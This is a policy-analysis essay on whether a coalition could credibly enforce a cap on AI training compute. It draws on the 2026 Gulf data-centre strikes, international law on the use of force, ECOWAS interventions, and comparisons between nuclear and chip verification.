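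A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Kahn (2026) counts it among the sites that drones or missiles struck, but Amazon said a drone had landed nearby. The company's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), described structural damage and disrupted power. The attacks interrupted banking and payments, and Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A month later, Iran reportedly hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, traces this report to one unnamed source cited by the Financial Times, although Bahrain's government confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack.

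Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that an accident in one won't stop the others. In the Emirates, the attack put two of the three zones out of action at once. A coalition with better weapons could disable a site it had located. But published accounts give little information about how many processors survived, and these sites sold general cloud services, so the attacks don't show how long a bombed AI training project would take to recover.

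That depends partly on when the attack comes.

| When the attack comes | What the target loses | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| During construction | The building and its power equipment | Most of its chips, if they are stored elsewhere |
| During training | The chips on site and any work since the last saved copy | Earlier copies of the model in other places |
| After training | Chips that it needs to run the model widely | The finished model |

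Developers save copies of a model throughout training because equipment often fails. If they keep a recent copy in another building, an attack on the twentieth day of a run may destroy only a few hours of work, and the main loss would be the chips. That loss could be enough to stop a small state under an embargo, since smuggling in another 1,000 H100s might take years. The strike would destroy the chips the state already had, which an embargo can't do, and the embargo would slow their replacement. This is probably the strongest case for using force to uphold a compute cap.

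At the other extreme, a strike that destroyed 100,000 chips in China, enough for a frontier project, would remove about 9 percent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI attributes to the country. The strike would risk a nuclear war to delay the project by some months. China could assemble another cluster from chips used for less important work and replace the rest from its own factories. It would also have a strong reason to disperse or bury the new cluster.

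Attacking a data centre's power supply is less destructive than striking its computer rooms, but the effect is also less lasting. The blackout might last until new transformers arrive, which can take more than a year, but the chips would survive. The servers from a 1,000-chip cluster weigh 16 tonnes and would fit in a few lorries, so their owner could move them to another building with enough electricity. To destroy the chips, a coalition has to hit the rooms that contain them, where there may also be staff and other customers' computers.

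Once a state has trained a model, the coalition can't be sure of destroying every copy. Iran's missing uranium poses a similar problem, except that uranium can't be copied. An attack on data centres could still limit how the state uses the model, because running thousands of copies for research or war requires many chips. It would do much less to stop someone from asking a single copy how to make a pathogen.

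The events in the Gulf also showed that the coalition's data centres abroad can be exposed to retaliation. Iran could hit American-owned data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain more easily than those in Virginia. A state whose data centre the coalition attacks may choose the same targets, so the governments that host them have a reason to oppose such an attack. The United States has encouraged AI development in the Gulf, which gives any enemy within range more targets.

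### Whether force would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A coalition that announces it will bomb unlicensed data centres may therefore break the law even if it never carries out the threat. The two main exceptions are self-defence and force authorised by the UN Security Council.

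The first is authorisation by the Security Council, which can declare a threat to peace and approve military action if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. If the United States and China led the coalition, they might persuade the other three permanent members to act against a small state with few allies. But a permanent member could veto any use of force against itself.

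The second is self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when the threat leaves it no choice and no time to deliberate. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, set out this test after British forces destroyed the American steamer Caroline in 1837. Article XII also relies on self-defence, and Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger may make pre-emptive action necessary.

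A training run isn't an armed attack, and it is hard to call one imminent under the traditional test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states should also consider whether they would have a later chance to defend themselves effectively. He was writing about armed groups, but his reasoning would help a coalition justify striking a project on the verge of superintelligence. It would do little to justify an attack over a run of 10^24 FLOP, since many models of that size already exist and their owners have not attacked anyone.

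Israel claimed self-defence after attacking the Osirak reactor, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The destruction of Al Kibar drew very little official protest. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, and many governments and lawyers rejected that claim. States have therefore tolerated some preventive attacks without agreeing that the law permits them.

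Article XII can't fill the gap when the target is a state outside the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't accepted them, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter duties priority over those in any other agreement. Members can promise not to punish one another for an attack, which would reduce the consequences each would face for acting, but they can't remove an outsider's right to defend itself. A state that withdraws is in a similar position, whatever the companion text says. Members could consent in advance to force on their own territory, as some African states have done through regional organisations, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects when force is about to be used.

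Sabotage and interdiction can also be illegal. A cyberattack that destroys equipment can count as a use of force, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law on cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as one. Less destructive interference may not count as force but still violate the target's sovereignty. States may respond to an illegal act with otherwise illegal measures that don't involve force, but a state that never signed the compute cap breaks no promise by exceeding it. The coalition may lawfully search a ship with its flag state's consent, but blockading the target's ports is an act of aggression unless the Security Council has approved it or the coalition is acting in self-defence.

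The laws of war would also restrict the choice of target. A data centre that serves banks and hospitals is normally a civilian object, and an attacker may strike it only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Developing a powerful commercial model may not count as such a contribution. The Gulf outages show that the harm can spread far beyond the building.

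Powerful states have attacked without legal authority before and could do so again. The law affects them mainly through the partners they need for bases, airspace and intelligence. When the United States sent bombers from England to attack Libya in 1986, France and Spain refused to let them use their airspace, and the detour added about 1,300 miles each way.

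## How to judge whether a coalition will act

The target of a threat has to estimate f, the chance that the coalition will carry out the penalty after detecting a violation. The earlier examples set f at 0.5 for convenience, but a real target has to infer it from what the coalition did in the past, what it stands to gain or lose now, and what it has already spent or promised. Political scientists disagree about which of these kinds of evidence leaders use. A coalition is also harder to predict than a single state, because the target has to anticipate several governments' decisions.

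### Past conduct and present interests

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out without intolerable losses, and whether it cares enough about the issue to do so. He finds that they pay little attention to whether the other side kept its word in the past. He draws on what leaders and their advisers said and wrote in private during the crises of 1938 and 1939, the disputes over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

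The Berlin crises are the best support for Press's argument that a state's past conduct doesn't affect whether others believe its threats. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another in 1961 and let that pass too. Press finds that American and British officials nevertheless took him more seriously, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing.

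Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press looked for the effects of reputation too late. Challengers avoid states that stood firm before and pick on states that backed down, so reputation may already have had its effect by the time a crisis begins, and a study of crises misses the challenges that were deterred. They instead analyzed statistics on the outbreak of disputes between states, and found that a state that had backed down was more likely to face new challenges, even in circumstances unlike those of the original dispute. They also object to treating reputation and interests as competing explanations, because other states infer a state's interests partly from its past actions.

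Their result is a correlation, and a hidden factor, such as a weak government, may lead a state both to back down and to attract challengers. But the two studies are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. A coalition that has retreated before may find more governments willing to test its rules. Once a dispute begins, those governments will probably give the most weight to what the coalition could lose in that dispute.

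### Signals that cost something

A bluffing coalition can issue the same warning as a sincere one, so the target learns little from the warning alone. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a threat more informative. A government can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to act, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money now that it won't get back whatever happens.

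Suppose a government values stopping a violation at 6 but would lose 10 by imposing the penalty. Acting would leave it 4 worse off, so it won't act. If it would also lose 5 in public support by breaking a promise to act, it is better off acting, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. Spending 5 on a military parade doesn't change the choice, because the money is gone whether or not the government acts. The target can only take the parade as a sign that the government cares more than expected.

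Some spending costs money up front and also makes a threat cheaper to carry out. If the government moves troops to the border and this covers half the cost of the operation, it has only 5 left to pay, and acting now leaves it 1 better off. A compute coalition could get the same effect by stockpiling the minerals that China might withhold in retaliation, which would make the penalty cheaper to impose.

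In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war because it makes retreat harder. The model assumes that somebody will punish an empty threat, and the evidence on that is mixed. Michael Tomz tested it in 2007 by describing a foreign invasion to a sample of Americans. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read that the president threatened to stop the invader and then stayed out than among those who read only that he stayed out. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later found that part of this disapproval was for making the threat at all. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and concluded that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to prevent them from backing down, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent.

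Voters are therefore unlikely to force a government to carry out a threat to bomb a data centre. Few of them will know what the compute cap is, and many would be relieved if the government backed down. Legislators who wrote the rule, or allies who gave up trade because they relied on it, are more likely to punish the government for backing down. A coalition member can also tell its critics that a partner failed to do its part, an excuse that a state acting alone doesn't have.

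### What the record of threats leaves out

As Drezner argued about sanctions, threats that work never lead to a penalty. Counting how often a coalition has carried out its threats is therefore a misleading way to judge whether it will act.

Suppose a coalition makes 100 threats, of which 50 are sincere and 50 are bluffs. Targets can tell them apart fairly well, and give in to 40 of the sincere threats and 10 of the bluffs. The coalition then carries out the 10 remaining sincere threats and drops the 40 remaining bluffs. It has followed through on only 20 percent of the threats that failed, although half of all its threats were sincere. The estimate drawn earlier from Drezner's trade and environmental disputes, that the United States imposed sanctions after about 57 percent of failed threats, has the same flaw, because it covers only governments that had some reason to doubt Washington.

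A long period without violations is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that the threat works, or that no state has wanted to break the rules. An observer can learn more from cases where a coalition's threat failed to deter a violation, by comparing those in which the coalition then acted with those in which it didn't.

### The arithmetic of several governments

Suppose five governments have promised to impose a penalty, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that the penalty takes effect depends on how many of them must act.

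| What the penalty requires | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| All five governments | 59 percent |
| Any four of the five | 92 percent |
| Any three of the five | 99 percent |
| The lead state, acting alone | 90 percent |
| Either the lead state or the other four together | 97 percent |

A coalition that can act only if all five of its member governments do is unreliable even when each government is fairly reliable. For the coalition to have a 90 percent chance of acting, each member would have to be about 98 percent likely to act, assuming they decide independently.

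In practice, the five governments' decisions are not independent. If all five judge the same evidence and share the same fears, they will tend to act or refuse together, and the chance that all of them act could rise as high as 90 percent. If each has its own reason for dropping out and no two drop out at once, it could fall to 50 percent. A lead state that can impose the penalty alone removes most of this uncertainty, and its decision may also lead the others to act. But the target then has to change only one government's mind.

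The number of governments a coalition needs depends on what it threatens to withhold. The Netherlands alone can withhold ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. High-bandwidth memory comes from companies in South Korea and the United States, so both governments have to refuse. For rented compute, the coalition needs every country with enough suitable data centres, because any one that stays out can take the business the others turn away. A threat is therefore more believable when a single government controls the supply than when many countries have to act together, even if all of them are sincere.

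### ECOWAS in the Gambia, Niger and Benin

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has threatened or used force several times in similar circumstances, with different results. Fifteen countries founded it in 1975 to promote trade, but it sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990, and a 1999 protocol allows it to intervene when somebody overthrows an elected government or tries to. Its disputes concern coups and elections, and its targets are much weaker than most states with large data centres. But its members, its rules and usually its leading power stayed much the same between crises, so comparing the cases shows which signs reliably indicated that it would act.

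In December 2016 the Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election to Adama Barrow, conceded, and then withdrew his concession. *How Africa Shapes International Law* (Birath, 2024) describes the growing pressure on him. The regional bloc ECOWAS tried mediation, declared on 17 December that it would enforce the result, and on 23 December named Senegal to lead a military operation. Nigeria offered ships and aircraft. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and troops crossed the border the same day. They paused to let Jammeh negotiate, and he left the country on 21 January.

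Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later, ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened force unless the new rulers restored him within a week. In *A Test for West African Regionalism*, Mathur (2024) calls such an early threat of force surprising, because ECOWAS usually considered force only after exhausting mediation and sanctions. Mali and Burkina Faso, also under military rule, said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war. The deadline passed on 6 August.

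ECOWAS then made its threat sound more serious. On 10 August it ordered its standby force to deploy. On 18 August one of its commissioners said that the defence chiefs had chosen a date for the operation and that every active member except Cabo Verde had agreed to send troops. A week later ECOWAS said it would explore diplomacy, and it never sent troops. In September Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso signed a defence pact called the Alliance of Sahel States, and all three left ECOWAS in January 2025.

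On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon's government asked for help, and Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, ordered air strikes on the plotters' positions and sent troops to Cotonou, the main city (Obasi, *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*). The same day, ECOWAS ordered in troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone (Ulebor, *ECOWAS deploys troops to Benin to uphold constitutional order*, 2025). *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (African Business, 2025) calls this the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol. But *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025) gives most of the credit to Benin's own army, which foiled the plot within hours with Nigerian and French support.

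| | The Gambia, 2017 | Niger, 2023 | Benin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | An army of about 2,500 that sided with Barrow | An army of at least 25,000, with Mali and Burkina Faso promising to help | Part of the army |
| Force that ECOWAS or its members sent | About 7,000 troops | None | Nigerian aircraft and about 260 Nigerian soldiers, with more ordered from three other states |
| Lead state | Senegal, with Nigerian support | Nigeria, divided at home | Nigeria |
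| Local allies | The army and much of the public | A captive president | The president and most of the army |
| Outside powers | The African Union and UN backed the election result | Algeria opposed force | France gave surveillance and logistical help |
| Who consented | A new president who did not yet control the country | A deposed president who no longer controlled it | A government still in office |

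#### Numbers and the lead state's will

ECOWAS had nearly three soldiers for every Gambian soldier, and it would have needed about 70,000 troops to have the same ratio against Niger's army. It has trouble raising far smaller forces. Megatrends Afrika's *The ECOWAS Counter-Terrorism Force* (2026) reports that ECOWAS defence chiefs announced a force of 260,000 in 2025 to fight jihadists, then cut the plan to 1,650 in February 2026 because members had offered so little. Even the smaller force would cost $410 million a year, about as much as ECOWAS's entire annual budget.

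Nigeria's armed forces, with about 230,000 personnel, could have supplied many of the soldiers. *What would ECOWAS's threat to use force to restore democracy in Niger look like?* (Asadu, 2023) quotes a researcher who doubted that Niger's army could resist a joint force for long. But Nigeria lacked the will to fight. Its northern states share a long border, trade and family ties with Niger, and a former governor called the proposed operation a war between brothers. People protested in the northern state of Kano, and the Senate urged a peaceful approach. On 24 August, Tinubu told Muslim clerics that he was the one holding ECOWAS back.

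Nigeria had a great deal at stake in Niger, but this did not make it more likely to use force, since a war would have harmed many of those interests. In Benin, its western neighbour, all of Nigeria's interests favoured intervention. An AFP report in Digital Journal cites Obasi's view that Nigeria probably feared a new junta there would join the Sahel alliance. To judge whether a lead state will act, an observer should ask how much the penalty itself would harm that state, as well as how much it dislikes the violation.

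#### Local allies and time

In the Gambia and Benin, ECOWAS helped people who already had soldiers on their side, but in Niger it would have had to defeat the army and then protect a president whom the army was holding captive. Mathur also reports that the threat turned many people in Niger against ECOWAS, which they accused of serving France. The coup leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, refused to meet its envoys and later said the seven-day ultimatum had angered him. That may have been an excuse, but the deadline did give him a week to find allies.

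The response in Benin gave the plotters no time to consolidate control. MyJoyOnline suggests that ECOWAS had learned from Niger, where it was not organised to intervene in the first hours and the new rulers were in control by the time it had a plan. A compute coalition would face the same problem with a month-long training run, which could finish before the members agreed on a response, so they would have to prepare the penalty before they found a violation.

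Host consent also makes an operation smaller and easier to end. Nigeria's soldiers in Benin went home on 30 January 2026 after a farewell ceremony with the Beninese army, according to Benin Web TV's *Security cooperation*. CKN Nigeria's *Nigerian Army Deployed Troops To Benin Republic* (2026) reports that they came back in April to patrol around the presidential election and inauguration. A government hiding a data centre won't invite anyone in, so the closest match to a hostile compute violator is Niger, where ECOWAS imposed sanctions but never sent troops.

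#### What the law permitted

Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. ECOWAS sent troops into the Gambia without it. The Council passed a resolution that day supporting ECOWAS's political efforts, but several members said explicitly that it did not authorise force. Birath shows that the Council has tended to respond favourably after unauthorised interventions. It commended ECOWAS for those in Liberia in 1990 and Sierra Leone in 1997. She argues that this record could stop the Council from condemning similar operations in future, though she acknowledges that the legal theory is largely untested.

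Without authorisation, the legal case for intervening rests mostly on consent, and Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, describes two forms it can take. A government can invite foreign troops at the time. Traditionally this right belongs to whoever controls the country, which would exclude Bazoum and perhaps Barrow, although African practice increasingly favours whoever won the election. Alternatively, ECOWAS can rely on consent given in advance, which lawyers dispute, as the last section noted. Niger gave this consent by ratifying the 1999 protocol, whose Article 25(e) covers coups. Niyo thinks the ultimatum to Niger was an illegal threat of force unless one of these forms of consent made it lawful.

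The same treaty clause covered both Niger and Benin, and the Council authorised force in neither, so the law did not decide what happened. The difference was that Benin had a government in office that could ask for help, which made the intervention easier to defend in law and much easier to carry out. A compute treaty could include a clause like Article 25(e), with members agreeing in advance to penalties on their own territory. The clause would help the coalition explain its actions to its partners, but the evidence from Niger suggests it would add little to the target's estimate of f.

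#### Whether the failure in Niger hurt ECOWAS

ECOWAS acted in Benin despite its retreat in 2023, which fits Press's view that present power and interests matter more than reputation. But soldiers tried to seize power in Guinea-Bissau and then Benin within a fortnight in late 2025, which fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that a retreat invites challenges. Coups have many local causes, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

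Guinea-Bissau also shows why not to read too much into Benin. Chatham House's *West Africa needs regional solutions to combat the escalating Sahel security crisis* (2025) notes that soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau less than two weeks before the coup attempt in Benin. Amani Africa's *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS's response* argues that ECOWAS at first responded as firmly as it had in the Gambia but could not follow through. ECOWAS already had a small stabilisation force in Guinea-Bissau, which suggests that troops in place are a weak sign that a coalition will act if nobody has decided what they are for.

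ECOWAS also decides more slowly than its rules require. Mathur points out that the 1999 protocol lets its security council decide by a two-thirds majority, but that in practice leaders decide by consensus. *Reforming ECOWAS* (Sow and Li, 2025) proposes formal voting on questions of democracy and governance. This would move decisions from the first row of the table above towards the second or third, but it would not make a reluctant member send troops.

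### Signs worth watching

In August 2023, official statements suggested that ECOWAS would go to war in Niger. It had set a deadline, ordered a deployment, secured pledges from nearly all its members and chosen a secret date to intervene. But it had not massed an invasion force at the border, found the money or won the Nigerian Senate's support. In the Gambia, by contrast, the troops were in position before the final deadline. The following signs are harder to fake than a statement.

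1. The means are already in place. Troops are at the border, or a licence requirement is in force, so that the coalition can impose the penalty within days.
2. The penalty starts by itself. If a government has to obtain a licence before it can buy chips, officials can punish it by doing nothing. A threat to "consider measures" requires a new decision, and each new decision gives the target an opportunity to lobby.
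3. Members have already paid. Their companies have lost sales, or their governments have bought stocks of materials that the target might withhold. The payment counts for more if it lowers the remaining cost of acting.
4. Legislatures have passed the law. A statute is slower to reverse than a president's order, and it shows that the government's opponents have accepted some of the cost. The exact wording matters, since many sanctions laws let the president waive the penalty.
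5. Exemptions are few. Every exemption shows where a member valued its own trade or friendships above the rule. A narrow exemption for hospitals says little about resolve, but one for a member's largest exporter says a great deal.

None of these signs proves that a coalition will act. Having the means in place did not help in Guinea-Bissau, and the Nigerian Senate approved the operation in Benin only after the air strikes. The signs are most useful when considered together and when used to compare threats.

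The table applies them to the threats that earlier sections described, as they stood at the start of December 2026. The last column is a rough judgement that assumes the coalition has detected the violation.

| Threat | Signs that it is serious | Signs that it is not | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips to a data centre that rents too much compute to Chinese customers | The US licence rule is in force, and refusal takes no further decision | Several exemptions, doubtful legal authority and a history of reversals | Likely |
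| Lowering a transit country's status in the US export system | The rule names this penalty | BIS promises only to consider it and gives no test | Uncertain |
| Applying US rules to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers without their consent | A bill sets a 150-day deadline | Congress had not passed it by mid-November, and both countries are exempt from the present rule | Uncertain, and less likely if they resist together |
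| Cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar | The law exists, and Washington has used it on small banks | Washington has spared every large one | Unlikely |
| Striking a data centre that breaks a compute cap | A draft treaty describes the procedure | No treaty, no assigned forces and no agreed threshold | Very unlikely against a nuclear power |

A coalition is most likely to follow through when the penalty is the mildest available and one government controls it. Its threats are therefore more credible when it wants to keep chips away from a small importer than when it needs a great power to shut down machines the great power already owns.

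Two dates early in 2027 will give better evidence of whether a coalition will act than any statement. The Affiliates Rule, which would extend US trade blacklisting to subsidiaries of listed companies, is suspended until January. If Washington suspends it again, other governments will learn that China's threat over rare earths still works. The grace period for data centres with existing Chinese contracts ends on 17 February, and their owners will then see whether BIS refuses licences, grants them freely or extends the deadline. A refusal that lost Nvidia a large order would be especially informative, because the United States would be bearing part of the loss itself.

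### Whether alarm would guarantee enforcement

Nobody has yet tried to enforce a compute cap, so some advocates use leaders' motives to predict whether they would enforce one. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would leave violators undeterred. But he adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. He offers no evidence for this claim. If it were true, the weak signs in the last row of the table would matter less.

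A government that halts profitable research at home gives some evidence that its threats are sincere, because a bluffing government would be less willing to take the loss. Halting also changes the government's interests, since a state that has stopped its own project has more to lose if a rival carries on in secret.

But stopping one's own project and forcing another state to stop are separate decisions with different downsides. Suppose a leader rates the harm from superintelligence at 100. Stopping the country's own project would lower the probability of that harm by 30 percentage points, a benefit of 30, with a downside of 20, so the leader stops it. Bombing a rival's data centre would lower the probability by only 10 points, because the rival would rebuild, and the expected harm from retaliation is 50, so the leader does not bomb. Even if the leader rated the harm from superintelligence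 at 300, the benefit of the strike would be 30, still less than 50. If the target were a small state that could not retaliate, and the downside of a strike were only 5, the same leader would also strike, provided the small state's project was just as dangerous. A single training run slightly above a strict cap would not be that dangerous.

Leaders can also leave enforcement to other governments, which they can't do with their own restraint. In the nuclear field, the governments readiest to use force against others were not the ones that had restrained themselves. Most states that gave up nuclear weapons or never sought them have not attacked another state's programme. The attacks described in the last section came from the United States, which has nuclear weapons, and Israel, which almost certainly does.

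West Africa offers a closer test of whether alarm leads to action. ECOWAS leaders had good reason to fear coups in 2023, since any of them could be the next to fall. Mathur thinks this fear helps explain why they threatened Niger so quickly, and an ECOWAS commissioner spoke of drawing "a line in the sand". They were probably sincere, but after they made the threat, it became clear how much they would have to sacrifice to carry it out. A coup is a much smaller danger than the one Barnett has in mind, and leaders who expected human extinction might accept sacrifices that ECOWAS would not.

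How a coalition's governments would respond to cheating depends on what they fear. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival can restart its own project, which is easier than going to war. The United States did this with missiles. In 2014 it accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It failed to bring Russia back into compliance, and in 2019 it left the treaty and tested a missile that the treaty had banned. A government that fears the technology itself, whoever builds it, gains nothing by restarting, so Barnett's argument is much stronger for that government.

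The two fears lead to the same behaviour as long as everyone complies, so a target could not tell from a domestic halt which one it faced. It would learn more from the coalition's response to the first violation. If the members kept their own projects closed while penalising the violator, the next government would have good reason to raise its estimate of f.

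## How scale and verification change the comparison with past cases

No coalition has tried to enforce a compute cap, so estimates of how well a coalition would do must rely on past disputes over coups, reactors and machine tools. A past case supports a conclusion about compute only if the conditions that decided it would also hold for compute. The table compares six past cases with a compute cap. For CoCom, the target is a member government that had to restrain its own exporters, because the committee never tried to make the Soviet Union obey a rule. The economic ratios are rough and treat the United States as the enforcer.

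| Case | Enforcers' power against the target's | How visible compliance is | How long a violation takes | What the target gives up | States that must help | Can the violation be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | Nearly 3 to 1 in troops | Fully public | No time, then it continues daily | The presidency | Two | Yes |
| Niger | About 9 to 1 in troops, counting all of Nigeria's | Fully public | A day, then it continues | Control of the state | Nigeria and several others | Yes, but it gets harder each week |
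| Osirak | Israel had the better air force, Iraq the larger army | Building visible, purpose disputed | Years | Its main reactor | None | The reactor yes, the knowledge no |
| Libya | Hundreds to 1 in economic output | Hidden until inspectors came | Years | An unfinished weapons programme | Two, plus the UN for its own sanctions | Yes |
| Iran | Over 40 to 1 in economic output | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Years to build the plants, weeks to enrich | Part of an established industry | Six for the 2015 deal, plus the main oil buyers | Partly |
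| CoCom | About 2 to 1 in economic output, against Japan | Poor | Two years in the Toshiba case | Export sales | Every country that makes the goods | No |
| Compute cap | From hundreds to 1 down to less than 2 to 1 | Good above 10,000 chips, poor at 1,000 | One to five months | Anything from rental income to a place at the frontier of AI | One for lithography machines, four for most of the chip supply, dozens for rented compute | No |

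The power ratio alone is a poor guide to whether a coalition will use force. It limits what the coalition can do, but the decision to act depends on the losses the coalition expects to suffer. Nigeria's advantage over Niger was about three times the one ECOWAS had in the Gambia, yet ECOWAS sent troops to the Gambia but not to Niger.

### A president is public and a training run is not

In January 2017 anyone could check whether Yahya Jammeh had given up the Gambian presidency by seeing whether he left the country. Nobody outside a data centre can check in the same way whether its chips have stayed below 10^24 FLOP. This lowers d, the chance of detection. It also raises w, the chance of punishment after compliance, because a government that complied can't easily prove it.

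The short time a violation can take makes this worse. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest widely used nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. Earlier and weaker systems repeatedly missed secret facilities, but in each case the state abandoned the weapons programme, or others discovered it, before it produced a weapon. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, Iran began investing secretly in its nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and an opposition group exposed it in 2002. If a coalition took three years to find a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, the owner could already have finished more than thirty training runs at the MIRI draft's limit.

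The good verification record that Baker describes also comes from systems that the inspected states had accepted. It is encouraging for a treaty between willing members, but a coalition can infer much less from it about a state that keeps inspectors out.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

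The equivalent number of chips depends on how long the owner is prepared to wait. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s to finish in a month, 80 to finish in a year and 16 to finish in five years. In contrast, 5 kilograms of uranium will never be enough for a bomb, however long the owner waits. Chips can also be reused, unlike the uranium in a bomb, so 1,000 of them can finish a dozen such runs a year. An inspector therefore has to account for what the chips did all year as well as how many there are.

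Counting the chips would be manageable. The IAEA already accounts for more than 200,000 significant quantities, mostly plutonium inside spent reactor fuel, while the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would make about 20,000 batches of 1,000. Chips are also easier to count in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if none were stolen. The MIRI draft would require each state to register its chips by location, type and serial number. Scher and colleagues would also count broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that no government could hide a cluster by reporting it as scrap.

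If a coalition failed to trace 1 percent of the world's AI chips, about 200,000 would be missing from its register, enough for two frontier projects or 200 clusters of 1,000 chips. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few civilian uses, so an undeclared store of either is suspicious in itself, but a thousand AI chips could belong to a bank or a film studio. Enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chips also don't set off radiation detectors at a border.

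Hendrycks and colleagues recommend treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. One of their reasons is that they found a correlation above 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. That is a good reason to control who buys chips, but it doesn't help an outsider find out which of several thousand ordinary buildings holds them.

The IAEA's deadlines show how little time there would be. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into bomb parts in weeks. An agency that met the same deadline for chips would discover a training run on 1,000 H100s at about the time the run finished.

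### Targets that can hit back, and models that can't be recalled

The Gambia could do its neighbours little harm, but China can withhold rare earths, stop exports of cheap chips that European carmakers need, and fight a nuclear war. This ability to retaliate lowers f, the chance that the coalition follows through, for every penalty that China would notice. The closest precedent for China is the Soviet Union under CoCom. Western governments denied the Soviet Union goods for more than forty years, but never used CoCom to order it to shut something down.

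Other rows of the table are closer comparisons for weaker states. A small state with a few thousand chips resembles Libya, which had bought its equipment from abroad, could not easily replace it and wanted to trade with the coalition. Transit and supplier countries resemble the CoCom members, whose own companies were the problem. The nuclear strikes are evidence about attacks on large, fixed sites, but a 1,000-chip cluster fits in a few lorries and could be moved.

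ECOWAS could reverse Jammeh's refusal by installing his successor, and inspectors could ship Libya's centrifuges out of the country, but a coalition could not undo a model's training. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few, so its owner needs very little hardware to keep using it. Of the fifteen ways he lists in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, he considers four reversible, including a lack of enforcement, and five almost impossible to reverse, including training a dangerous model. A coalition could therefore correct years of weak enforcement, but not the consequences of a single dangerous training run during that time.

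The permanence of a trained model matters most when the model is more dangerous than those already in circulation. If a state trains one more model of a size that dozens of developers passed years ago, its permanence adds little to the danger, though it does weaken the rule.

### Where a compute coalition has the advantage

The chip supply chain is much narrower than the nuclear one. Many countries mine uranium, and several have learned to build centrifuges. Baker counts the concentration of chip production as a major difference between the two fields, and this difference favours AI enforcement. CoCom had to watch thousands of kinds of goods from factories in many countries, while a chip coalition can focus on a handful of companies.

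The advantage may not last long enough for the coalition to build everything it would want. Ansari, writing in April 2026, adopts an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips with usage meters, location checks or off switches, and another four years for them to spread. Such chips would then be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. He himself estimates that the concentration of chip production will stop giving governments enough leverage somewhere between 2032 and 2036. In the best case, the chips would be in wide use more than four years before that leverage ran out, and in the worst case, two years after. The 2032 and 2036 dates are one engineer's judgement, but whether the chips spread before the leverage runs out matters more than the exact years.

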